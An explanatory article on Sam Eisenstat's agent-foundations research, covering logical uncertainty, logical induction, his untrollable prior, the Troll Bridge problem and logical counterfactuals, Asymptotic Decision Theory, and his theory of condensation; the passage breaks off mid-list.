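# Sam Eisenstat's work in agent foundations: logical uncertainty, decision theory and condensation

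## Eisenstat's background and his prior for unproved mathematics

Sam Eisenstat is a mathematician who works on agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making in order to understand and align very capable AI. He studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, where he did research in mathematical logic, and then worked at Google on automatically constructing deep learning models. In April 2017 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement mentions his earlier work on decision theory and counterfactuals, and his special interest in analogies between Bayesian reasoning and theories of logical uncertainty. MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in mid-2024 because, according to MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such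 work would succeed in time. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache et al., 2024), a paper on causality that Eisenstat co-authored, still listed him at MIRI that December. He now works on condensation, a theory of when two agents will form the same concepts, and his *Research directions in condensation* describes open problems in it.

One of MIRI's researchers gave one reason why people worried about AI spend years on probabilities for statements of arithmetic, in remarks published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Practical advanced AI will almost certainly not run on formal logic, the researcher wrote, but any general AI will have to manage uncertainty while being unable to deduce most of what follows from what it knows. Arithmetic is a good place to study this problem because the uncertainty there comes only from reasoning that hasn't been done. The problem also arises when an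 AI predicts its own behaviour, since an AI is a program and its beliefs about what it will do are beliefs about what a computation will output.

Eisenstat seems to have published little about his reasons. The nearest thing is a talk abstract on condensation, Eisenstat (2026), in *Concepts, information, and objectivity*. He wants a theoretical account of why neural networks learn representations that partly match each other and partly match human concepts.

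### Uncertainty about what already follows

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running, and the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Nothing about the output is random, but the person still doesn't know what it is. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about unproved mathematical truths. If A implies B, the theory requires that B be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and let B be that claim. Anything implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Enforcing the rule only after someone has proved the implication would avoid this, but as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*,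 it would not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof.

No program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities over Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such an assignment would give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, and would obey the laws of probability throughout. If a program could compute it, checking whether each sentence's probability was above one half would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and a classical theorem of logic shows that no algorithm that always halts can do that. So a theory of logical uncertainty has to give up either computability or coherence at finite times.

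In an early result, Eisenstat gave up the requirement that the distribution be computable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had shown that a coherent distribution can hold accurate beliefs about itself: whenever it gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain that it does so. Christiano's distribution referred to itself through a bare symbol added to the language, and he asked whether it could instead refer to itself through the formula that defines it. *A Limit-Computable, Self-Reflective Distribution*, which reports joint work by Eisenstat and the post's author, shows that it can. The distribution first searches for any proof, in the base theory, that it does *not* behave in some particular finite way. If it finds one, it behaves in exactly the way the proof rules out. A consistent theory therefore cannot rule out any such behaviour, and a fixed-point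 theorem then gives a distribution whose beliefs about itself are accurate.

Computing this distribution takes an oracle for the halting problem, so an ordinary program can only approach the values by revising its guesses, with no way to tell how close they are. The post describes the method as "technical and not fundamental". It has a major drawback, because the base theory can prove almost nothing specific about the distribution, and a self-reasoning agent would want such proofs. A commenter was less concerned, replying that as long as the distribution doesn't dogmatically believe falsehoods about itself, the rest can be learned by observation.

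### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* keeps computability and achieves coherence only in the limit. Its authors are Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. In the acknowledgements, they thank Eisenstat, among others, for comments and discussions. He is not a co-author, though he is often credited as one.

Logical induction models a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each sentence is a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day *n* is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A deductive process gradually publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters. A trader is a program that takes the prices so far as input and issues orders, and an efficient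 trader computes its strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Each day, a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems don't yet rule out by Boolean algebra. The trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed floor while the highest grows without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

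Garrabrant and colleagues require each order to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price where a trader buys and a price where it sells there is one where it does neither. Without this condition, traders could buy a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" at 49.9 cents and abruptly switch to selling it at 50, and no price would clear the market. The condition also makes the algorithm possible. The algorithm merges the traders into a single combined trader, admits more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader has no trade worth making.

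The criterion implies, among other things, that prices converge. If a sentence's price swung between 30 and 70 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share near the bottom and sell it near the top, making roughly 40 cents a cycle with never more than one share at risk. A logical inductor also learns frequencies it cannot derive. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the probability it assigns to the *n*th digit being a 7 approaches 10% as *n* grows, well before anyone computes the digit.

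Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources badly, that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, and that it has no way to decide what is worth thinking about. They call it a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account. It also lacks some of the properties they listed as desirable. For instance, it will not always become certain of a universal law after seeing every instance of it, because no computable method can combine that with the coherence they wanted.

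### How to troll a Bayesian

A logical inductor does not respond to a new theorem by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed prior. A simpler reasoner would do so, starting with computable probabilities over sentences and conditioning on each theorem as it came in. Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post that was online by May 2016, that the beliefs of the obvious versions of this reasoner need not settle. He calls a reasoner trollable if somebody who shows it only true theorems can drive its beliefs up and down without end.

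Demski's main proof is about a reasoner that conditions on "this sentence is provable". A shorter proof, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, covers a reasoner that conditions on the sentence itself. The shorter proof assumes that the probabilities are computable and respect Boolean algebra, and that no theorem has probability zero.

For any sentence A that the reasoner is unsure about, there is a theorem B to which it gives at most a 50% chance, given A. Otherwise, an algorithm could separate provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether the reasoner gives each more than a 50% chance, given A, and no algorithm can separate them. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is also a theorem, and the troll shows the reasoner that theorem.

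Let P(A) = 0.5 and P(B given A) = 0.4. Before the update the reasoner's belief divides into three parts: 0.2 on A with B, 0.3 on A without B, and 0.5 on not-A. Learning "A implies B" deletes the 0.3. What remains is 0.7, and A holds 0.2 of it, so P(A) drops to about 0.29. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(A \mid A \to B)}{P(\neg A \mid A \to B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times P(B \mid A),$$

and the odds of A go from 1 to 0.4. Something like this happens to people. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size, and on hearing of it a person may come to trust the axiom less.

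The updated reasoner still meets all three assumptions, so there is always another B, and the troll can find it by listing theorems and checking them one at a time. Three steps of the same size bring the probability of A down to 6%, and ten bring the odds to about one in ten thousand. The troll can raise the probability again by applying the same method to not-A. Five such steps would lift it from 6% to 86%, and the troll could then lower it again. This can go on forever if A is undecidable, or until someone proves A if it is provable, by which time the reasoner may have been confidently wrong for a long time.

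The harm comes from what the troll leaves out. Suppose the reasoner also gave B a 40% chance supposing not-A. Then showing it B outright would have left P(A) at 0.5, while showing it only the weaker theorem "A implies B" lowers P(A). Someone at MIRI objected to Demski that a reasoner who modelled the troll's habits could discount what it was shown, just as a person who sees coloured balls taken from a pit draws different conclusions depending on whether the picker is choosing at random. Demski found this attractive but had not found a good way to do it, and *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, a 2020 post that draws partly on conversations with Eisenstat, describes further trouble for Bayesians who try. Demski's main worry was that a reasoner might troll itself, without any malice, through its choice of which proofs to look for next.

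### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's theorem left a gap. It covers reasoners that update on a theorem, or on the theorem's being provable, and it leaves open whether some other piece of side information would rescue them. Eisenstat found one that does. Demski published the result in January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*, working largely from Eisenstat's notes. The construction is short:

1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive weight.
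2. Draw a sentence from μ and put it on a list. Keep drawing, and throw back any sentence that contradicts the list by Boolean algebra alone. Continue forever.
3. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it turns up anywhere on the list.
4. When a theorem arrives as the *n*th piece of news, condition on the event that the *n*th place on the list holds that theorem. Then move on to place *n* + 1.

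The first three steps were close to an older prior of Demski's, but the fourth was new, and Demski wrote of it, "Why didn't I think of that?" It treats the list as the order in which the world reveals mathematics, so the reasoner updates on the fact that a sentence was drawn at a certain moment, which is more specific than the fact that it is true. The whole procedure can be computed to any desired accuracy because checking Boolean consistency takes only a truth table, though a large one. Checking full logical consistency would again need a halting oracle.

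A toy case shows the difference this makes. Suppose A, B and their negations have equal weight, nothing else ever comes up, and "A implies B" has just arrived. If the next draw is A or not-A, the matter is settled. If it is B, A and not-A are still equally likely. If it is not-B, A is ruled out. That gives A a probability of 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8, where a conventional Bayesian starting from the same beliefs would have dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. So the troll still lowers this reasoner's probability for A, as it intended.

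The troll cannot keep P(A) moving indefinitely. As long as the list settles neither A nor not-A, the next draw has at least a μ(A) chance of being A, and discarding inconsistent sentences only raises that chance. So P(A) never falls below μ(A) and, by the same reasoning for not-A, never rises above 1 − μ(not-A). If A and not-A each have weight 0.01, P(A) stays between 1% and 99% however many implications the troll has shown. The troll can always find another B, but all the B's share a total weight of one, so they can never eliminate the chance of drawing A.

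The convergence proof shows that the belief in A can't oscillate forever between 1% and 99%, which the bounds alone would allow. A reader's version of the proof in the comments is easier to follow. With μ(A) still at 0.01, we choose a finite set of sentences that includes A and holds all but 0.0005 of the total weight. Repeated draws from μ will then reach A before any sentence outside the set about 95% of the time. Drawing A settles the question, because either A goes on the list or the list already contradicts it. Sentences outside the set can therefore change the belief in A by at most about five percentage points. The sentences in the set have finitely many combinations of truth values, so theorems can eliminate only finitely many. After the last elimination, new theorems can shift P(A) by at most about five points. A larger set gives a tighter bound, so the belief converges.

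The limit of a reasoner's beliefs depends only on which sentences it eventually sees, so two reasoners who see the same theorems of PA in different orders end up with the same beliefs. If they eventually see every theorem, those beliefs are fully coherent over PA, even though the reasoners never check anything beyond Boolean algebra.

There are two reasons not to be too impressed by the bounds. First, since the weights sum to one, only finitely many sentences can have weight above any given threshold. The floor is therefore tiny for nearly all sentences, and a troll can still cause large swings in their probabilities before they settle. Second, the reasoner never learns about the troll. After a million hand-picked theorems, it still expects the next one to be a random draw from μ. This assumption protects it, but the objection about the ball pit remains unanswered.

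Eisenstat's prior has some advantages over a logical inductor. Both converge to coherent beliefs, but his reasoner is a true Bayesian with an explicit lower bound on each belief, and the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that the limit is independent of the order of proofs. However, a logical inductor can learn from patterns that Eisenstat's reasoner misses. After the reasoner sees a billion digits of pi, its belief that some later digit is a 7 will stay roughly where μ put it, because no Boolean relation connects the digits. That belief will be 10% only if somebody built 10% into μ. Untrollability doesn't help with a problem described in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the field, which says that a Bayesian prior on mathematics, updated on whatever people prove, captures conjecture and intuition poorly unless one restricts the domain and crafts the prior carefully.

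### From sentences to programs

Alex Appel tried to add the missing learning in an extension published nine days later, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. Demski had earlier modified his own prior to draw programs that print lists of sentences, possibly infinite, instead of drawing single sentences, and Appel started from that idea. That modification gives positive probability to PA as a whole, with its infinitely many axioms, and lets a reasoner come to trust a program's later outputs after checking the early ones.

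The idea doesn't carry over directly. Eisenstat's prior is computable because there is a known time by which the draws will almost certainly have produced either A or not-A. If a program prints sentences forever, nobody can say whether it will ever print A. Appel avoided this problem by drawing checkers instead, which are programs that read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a fixed time limit. A program that tests for Boolean consistency is then one checker among many.

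In each round, the process draws a new checker and adds it to a pool if it accepts the whole history so far. The process then draws a sentence and tests whether each checker accepts adding that sentence or its negation. It removes checkers that run out of time or reject both options. It then chooses between the sentence and its negation at random, each with probability proportional to the total weight of the checkers that accept only that option, and permanently removes the checkers that accept only the other one. As real theorems come in, checkers that encode false rules should keep being removed, and the rules that hold in mathematics should come to dominate the predictions.

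Appel described these properties as "handwaving", and soon found a problem with one of them. A rule can be correct about every theorem so far and still reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation. The process would then discard the rule, so the prior assigns a probability close to one that a good rule will eventually stop applying. Appel tentatively proposed letting the drawing stop at such points and rescaling the probabilities of the sentence and its negation to sum to one. According to a later note on the post, the rescaled version can still be approximated in a known time, though with very loose bounds.

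## The Troll Bridge problem and what it shows about counterfactuals

When an agent is a fixed program, comparing two actions means asking what would happen if that program gave an output it doesn't give. Researchers call a statement about what would happen in that case a logical counterfactual.

Ordinary logic doesn't help much here, because a false statement implies everything. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and is programmed in a way that will lead it to take the five. Then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars" are both true in ordinary logic.

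A proof-based agent still uses this kind of "if". It searches PA for proofs of statements like "if I take this action, my payoff is 10", and takes the action with the best payoff it has proved. But a bad proof can make its own conclusion true. Suppose the agent first proves that taking the five gives a payoff of 5 and taking the ten gives 0. It then takes the five, and since it never takes the ten, the claim about the ten is trivially true. So PA can prove that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the claim is therefore provable.

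Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is then

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash P.$$

PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This may be surprising, since □P → P means only that P holds if PA proves it. The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this sort proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add not-P as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove P, which is equivalent to the enlarged theory being consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves P.

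The usual defence against these spurious proofs is the "chicken rule": if the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. PA then can't prove in advance that the agent will avoid an action, unless PA proves something false. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. As *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out, an agent doesn't observe the results of actions it never takes, so nothing guarantees that one using a logical inductor will learn to take the ten.

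### The proof-length counterexample

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant proposed a way to sort good counterfactuals from bad ones. He conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not-B", then B is what would really happen if A were true. The idea has some appeal because proving something silly about taking the ten typically requires first working out that the agent won't take it, which can be a long computation. Garrabrant left the conjecture informal, since "what would really happen" was a matter of intuition. The participants nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

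Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent in his counterexample has two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if it finds a PA proof that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so intuitively action 1 would yield 10. The agent can't prove this, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

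PA nevertheless proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The proof, carried out inside PA, starts by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, and the agent's search must have succeeded, so PA proves that the agent gets 10 if it takes action 1. PA can check a successful search, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", because it would then prove that the agent gets both 10 and 0. Since PA can't prove this, adding the supposition to PA's axioms leaves it consistent. PA plus the supposition thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the supposition.

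PA cannot prove the opposite claim, that the agent would get something other than 0, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. To meet the possible objection that it is unfair to compare a short proof with no proof, Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length *n*. PA can then prove both claims, and it proves that action 1 yields 10 by running the agent and seeing that it takes action 2. Any such proof must be longer than *n*, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only like log *n*.

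Eisenstat thought the argument also showed where the reasoning goes wrong. It infers from the agent's action that the proof search succeeded, though the search causes the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* calls this "causally backwards". In a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects, one predicts the result of an intervention by cutting the arrows into the chosen variable, so that only its effects change. Eisenstat argued that logic had no good counterpart to that cut.

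*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presented a revised conjecture that measured distances between statements by proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction. This gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but they can still be wrong.

### The bridge

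Abram Demski wrote the standard account of Eisenstat's best-known decision problem, *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credits all the results to Eisenstat and is less certain in crediting the story to "Tsvi", presumably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Demski mentions an "original post" that states the example abstractly, without the troll, and says the problem began as an attack on proof-length counterfactuals. Eisenstat's counterexample fits both descriptions, so the post he means is very probably the one that presents it. Changing the counterexample's payoffs from 10, 5 and 0 to 10, 0 and −10 turns it into Troll Bridge.

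An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth +10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which here means crossing when its proof system, PA, is inconsistent. Demski's agent compares proofs about both actions, but the argument only needs a simpler agent that crosses if it proves that crossing yields +10 and otherwise stays. The following reasoning can all take place inside PA.

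1. Suppose PA proves that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays +10, so PA proves that as well.
4. Crossing can't pay both −10 and +10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA can also check that the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
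6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
7. So, given only line 1, if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10.
8. In other words, if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves outright that crossing leads to −10.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross the bridge. Demski's version starts with the supposition in line 2 and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming it, which a commenter pointed out isn't valid in general. The order above avoids this problem, and Demski uses it for the probabilistic agent.

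Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. The agent reasons as though stepping onto the bridge would make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to its staying put, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent, and the bridge's safety depends on that consistency.

One commenter disagreed that the reasoning was bad and gave a sane-sounding version of it, in which the agent thinks, "If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so I had better not cross." Demski compared this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four but thinks, "Only bad players sacrifice their queen, and a bad player would bungle the mate, so I won't do it." After some discussion, he conceded that it is reasonable to expect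 further mistakes after a move that one has independent grounds to think foolish. He still objected to counting a move as foolish *only* because one expects to play badly after making it. By that standard, he allowed that the proof-based agent might be defensible, since it has a real reason never to take unproved risks.

Another commenter argued, rightly it seems, that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it walk onto the bridge should infer that its logic is broken and expect an explosion, but that the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to cross.

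### An agent that can take risks

The probabilistic version takes away the excuse that the agent needs proof. It has these assumptions:

- The agent assigns probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes and probability 1 to whatever it proves.
- It follows a chicken rule, so if it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses, and likewise for staying.
- Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff, conditional on taking that action, and stays if there is a tie.
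- The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, because the proof puts the payoff of crossing at −10, and staying pays 0. So the chicken rule must have made it cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, a proof that crossing is bad would imply that crossing is bad, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

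This agent makes an outright mistake. If it thought there was a 1% chance of crossing for the wrong reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. But it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses, so it stays, and it would stay even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

The argument depends on the agent's code, and one commenter noticed that the original proof fails if the agent's default action is crossing instead of staying. Demski restores the result by making the troll also punish crossing by default, though this makes the troll's idea of a dumb reason seem somewhat tailored to each agent. Demski accepts this because he wants to show supporters of a particular decision theory a case where they themselves would call its reasoning bad.

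The probabilistic agent described so far knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski argues that a limited agent fails too, provided it respects the proofs it sees and eventually sees the Löbian one. A reader objected that Löb's theorem concerns PA, not a finite search. Demski pointed to a bounded version of the theorem but acknowledged that the argument then needs further assumptions, because a bounded search may miss the right proof.

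Random exploration may not solve the problem, since the troll can count randomness as another dumb reason to cross. Demski reports that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each round, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. He doesn't include a proof of this claim. Whether the agent stops probably depends on the inductor. If the price of a theorem jumps to 1 as soon as its proof appears, traders who favour crossing lose their money, but if the price only climbs quickly, the Löbian step might fail. By contrast, an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs, can start out optimistic and keep crossing.

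Troll Bridge is unlikely to arise in real systems. Demski could imagine an alien superintelligence tricking a human-made AI in this way, but said the scenario "isn't exactly high on my list of concerns". It still counts against the proposals it targets, because they are meant to describe in general what would follow from an action, and one clear case where they give the wrong answer is evidence against them, however odd the case. The scenario's implausibility is a stronger objection to the demand that every decision theory must cross the bridge, and Demski lists as a possible conclusion that the problem is too hard.

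### Counterfactuals that need not follow proofs

Evidential decision theory rates an action by how well things go, on average, given that one takes it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would cause. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with an imaginary lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", with inconsistency in place of the lesion and crossing the bridge in place of smoking.

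Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for causal decision theory, broadly defined to include any theory whose counterfactuals may differ from conditional probabilities. An agent using such a theory can expect +10 from crossing even while supposing it has a proof that crossing yields −10. Under that supposition, it might still cross because crossing looked good, in which case the troll would not blow up the bridge. The step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "crossing is bad" then fails, so Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove that crossing is bad.

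Demski doubted for a long time that causal decision theory was a real answer, because he couldn't see what would make one logical counterfactual correct and another incorrect. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he says he gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think this question needed an answer. Probability theory made progress by setting a few coherence rules and leaving the rest of a person's beliefs up to that person. Demski's "subjective theory of counterfactuals" does the same for beliefs about what would happen. Its most permissive form has hardly any rule except that a counterfactual about something that actually happens must match what actually happens.

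Demski thinks the permissive form allows too much. He argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Eisenstat had favoured something like the permissive theory, but eventually accepted this argument.

Learning is also a problem. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor puts $10 in a big box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and a small box always holds $1. Suppose the agent believes that its choice has no influence on the boxes. It takes only the big box, as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that taking both would have paid $11, and no later observation can correct this, because it never sees the outcome of the choice it didn't make. Demski considers this a failure of the theory. Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's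 beliefs as perfectly reasonable if it suspects the predictor of rewarding only experiments. An agent with that suspicion could not learn, but the suspicion seems a poor reason to adopt a rule that prevents learning in the ordinary case.

Demski's preferred theory therefore has counterfactual expectations approach the conditional ones as experience accumulates, without being computed from them. An agent that expects +10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally, and 0 from staying avoids the Dutch book and crosses the bridge. A commenter objected that such an agent must be willing to disregard a conclusive proof that its counterfactual is wrong. Demski replied that this was the sacrifice he was making, and that the agent would never meet such a proof. That reply holds for the example, which stipulates that the two expectations agree, but Demski had not constructed a theory that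 makes them agree. One candidate was a bet that pays out if crossing goes well, gives a refund if the agent doesn't cross, and keeps its price when someone proves that crossing is bad. It would mean giving up the standard formula for conditional probability.

If counterfactuals have to come from experience, someone could supply experience the agent lacks. Eisenstat's result on "tiling", the question of when an agent would want its successors to decide as it does, requires feedback on actions the agent didn't take. Demski notes that a lone agent can't get such feedback but that a human supervisor could provide some, for instance by correcting the expectations that look most wrong. He thinks this might be useful for alignment, but cautions that people can't comment on every decision and aren't good at putting numbers on outcomes.

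### Asymptotic Decision Theory

Asymptotic Decision Theory, explained in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, is a more concrete proposal from the same line of research. The agent has a finite list of models of its environment, each of which takes a way of choosing actions and returns a payoff. In every round it keeps the models that correctly predict the payoff of what it actually does. From these it picks the model that predicts the highest achievable payoff and acts as that model recommends. A model that predicts too high a payoff tends to be dropped after the agent follows it and receives less. The agent can evaluate a model on any action, including ones it is sure not to take, so it doesn't need forced exploration.

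The list of models has to be finite. If a button always gave a shock and the list had a model for every *n* predicting that the shocks would stop after *n* presses, the optimistic agent would keep pressing forever. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* adds that the agent doesn't learn the right counterfactuals when it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

The original paper also contained a false theorem that the agent does at least as well in the long run as every strategy it considers. In the counterexample, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects this particular agent not to take, and one of the boxes is shiny and itself worth $10. The agent keeps noticing that the other box would have paid more, and averages about $5 a round, while always taking the plain box would have earned about $500 a round. A weaker conjecture, restricted to environments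 that don't exploit the agent's regret in this way, was still open when the improved write-up appeared, after one failed proof and two failed disproofs.

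## How condensation turns data into concepts

In Eisenstat's earlier work, the agent is given the terms it thinks in, such as the sentences of arithmetic or a list of models. Condensation is about choosing those terms. Eisenstat's 2025 paper, *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, studies which variables one should posit to explain some data, and when two agents who do this well will posit the same ones. John Wentworth's theory of natural latents has similar aims.

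The theory measures information as entropy. The entropy of a random variable X, in bits, is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip that comes up heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. It is zero when X determines Y. Entropy also limits how far data can be compressed. *Condensation: Motivation and Definitions* (Harwood, 2026) explains that the best code for a variable has an average length close to its entropy, and that no code for several variables can have an average length below their joint entropy.

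### Tagged notebooks

Compression makes the whole record as short as possible. Demski's review of the paper, *Condensation* (2025), gives the example of a diary of birds at a feeder. If most of the visitors are starlings, the diarist can shorten the diary by naming the bird only when it isn't a starling. But to look up one visit in a thoroughly compressed diary, the reader usually has to decompress all of it first. Condensation is measured by how much one has to read to answer a given set of questions, regardless of the total length. Demski hopes this will force the encoding to be "a beautiful scientific theory instead of an unintelligible compressed mess".

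He pictures an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions from a known list. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched, no matter how much shelf space the notebooks take up or how much thinking the clerk has to do.

Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations. Copying the equations into both notebooks would work well enough for visitors who ask about one subject, but visitors who ask about both would get the same material twice. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged for both subjects, avoids the duplication.

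In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Demski prefers to call these questions rather than observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes some concepts on them. The notebooks become latent variables, posited to explain the given ones. The tags on a notebook become the latent's contribution set, the set of given variables it helps to determine. Each non-empty set S of given variables has one latent Y_S, though most of these latents are usually constants that carry no information. The model's one firm rule is that the latents contributing to a given variable must together determine it exactly (Definition 4.2 in Eisenstat's paper).

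Eisenstat defines two scores for a set of questions A. The simple score adds up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to anything in A:

$$\text{simple}(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(Y_S).$$

This charges for each notebook as though someone had to read it alone. But a clerk who fetches a notebook always fetches every notebook that has all the same tags and more, so its text can rely on theirs. The conditioned score takes advantage of this:

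$$\chi(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \varnothing} H\big(Y_S \mid Y_T \text{ for every } T \supsetneq S\big).$$

The conditioned score is at most the simple score and at least the joint entropy H(X_A) of the answers. The lower bound holds because the fetched latents determine the answers, so coding all the latents takes at least H(X_A) bits.

### Three words and a topic

Suppose a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three more fair coins then each pick a word from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Each word has an entropy of 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Any two words have a joint entropy of only 3 bits because they share the topic, and all three together have 4 bits.

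One could store each word whole, under its own tag. One could also put the topic in a latent that contributes to all three words and keep only the choices separate. Or one could file the topic wrongly, under words 2 and 3 only, in which case word 1 must carry its own copy of the topic or the latents won't determine it. The conditioned scores are:

| Question | Joint entropy | Whole words | Topic under all three | Topic under words 2 and 3 |
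|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the correct filing has a conditioned score that equals the lower bound, the joint entropy, for every set of questions. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. A perfect condensation is best no matter how likely each question is, so nobody has to guess what visitors will ask.

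Keeping one notebook per question is "perfect" if visitors only ever ask one question or if the answers are independent of each other. Otherwise, it fails as soon as somebody asks about two related things, as the table's column for whole words shows. This answers a complaint in the comments on Demski's review that one notebook per question is always perfect. In reply to a similar worry, Demski said that the best condensation typically recovers the latents one would want to write down anyway, and recommended working through examples.

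Demski himself raises a better objection. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching everything with a matching tag, and he finds both assumptions hard to justify except by their consequences. If the clerk could instead follow fetching instructions in the top notebook, the most efficient system would store a separately compressed answer to every possible request, and no shared concepts would appear. Demski suggests penalizing the use of shelf space as well, which would again discourage duplication. He also notes that the theory ignores the computation required.

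### What two perfect condensations share

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, set out the main theorems. By Theorem 5.10, a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Any single given variable determines every latent that contributes to it. In the example, seeing "dog" is enough to know that the topic is animals.
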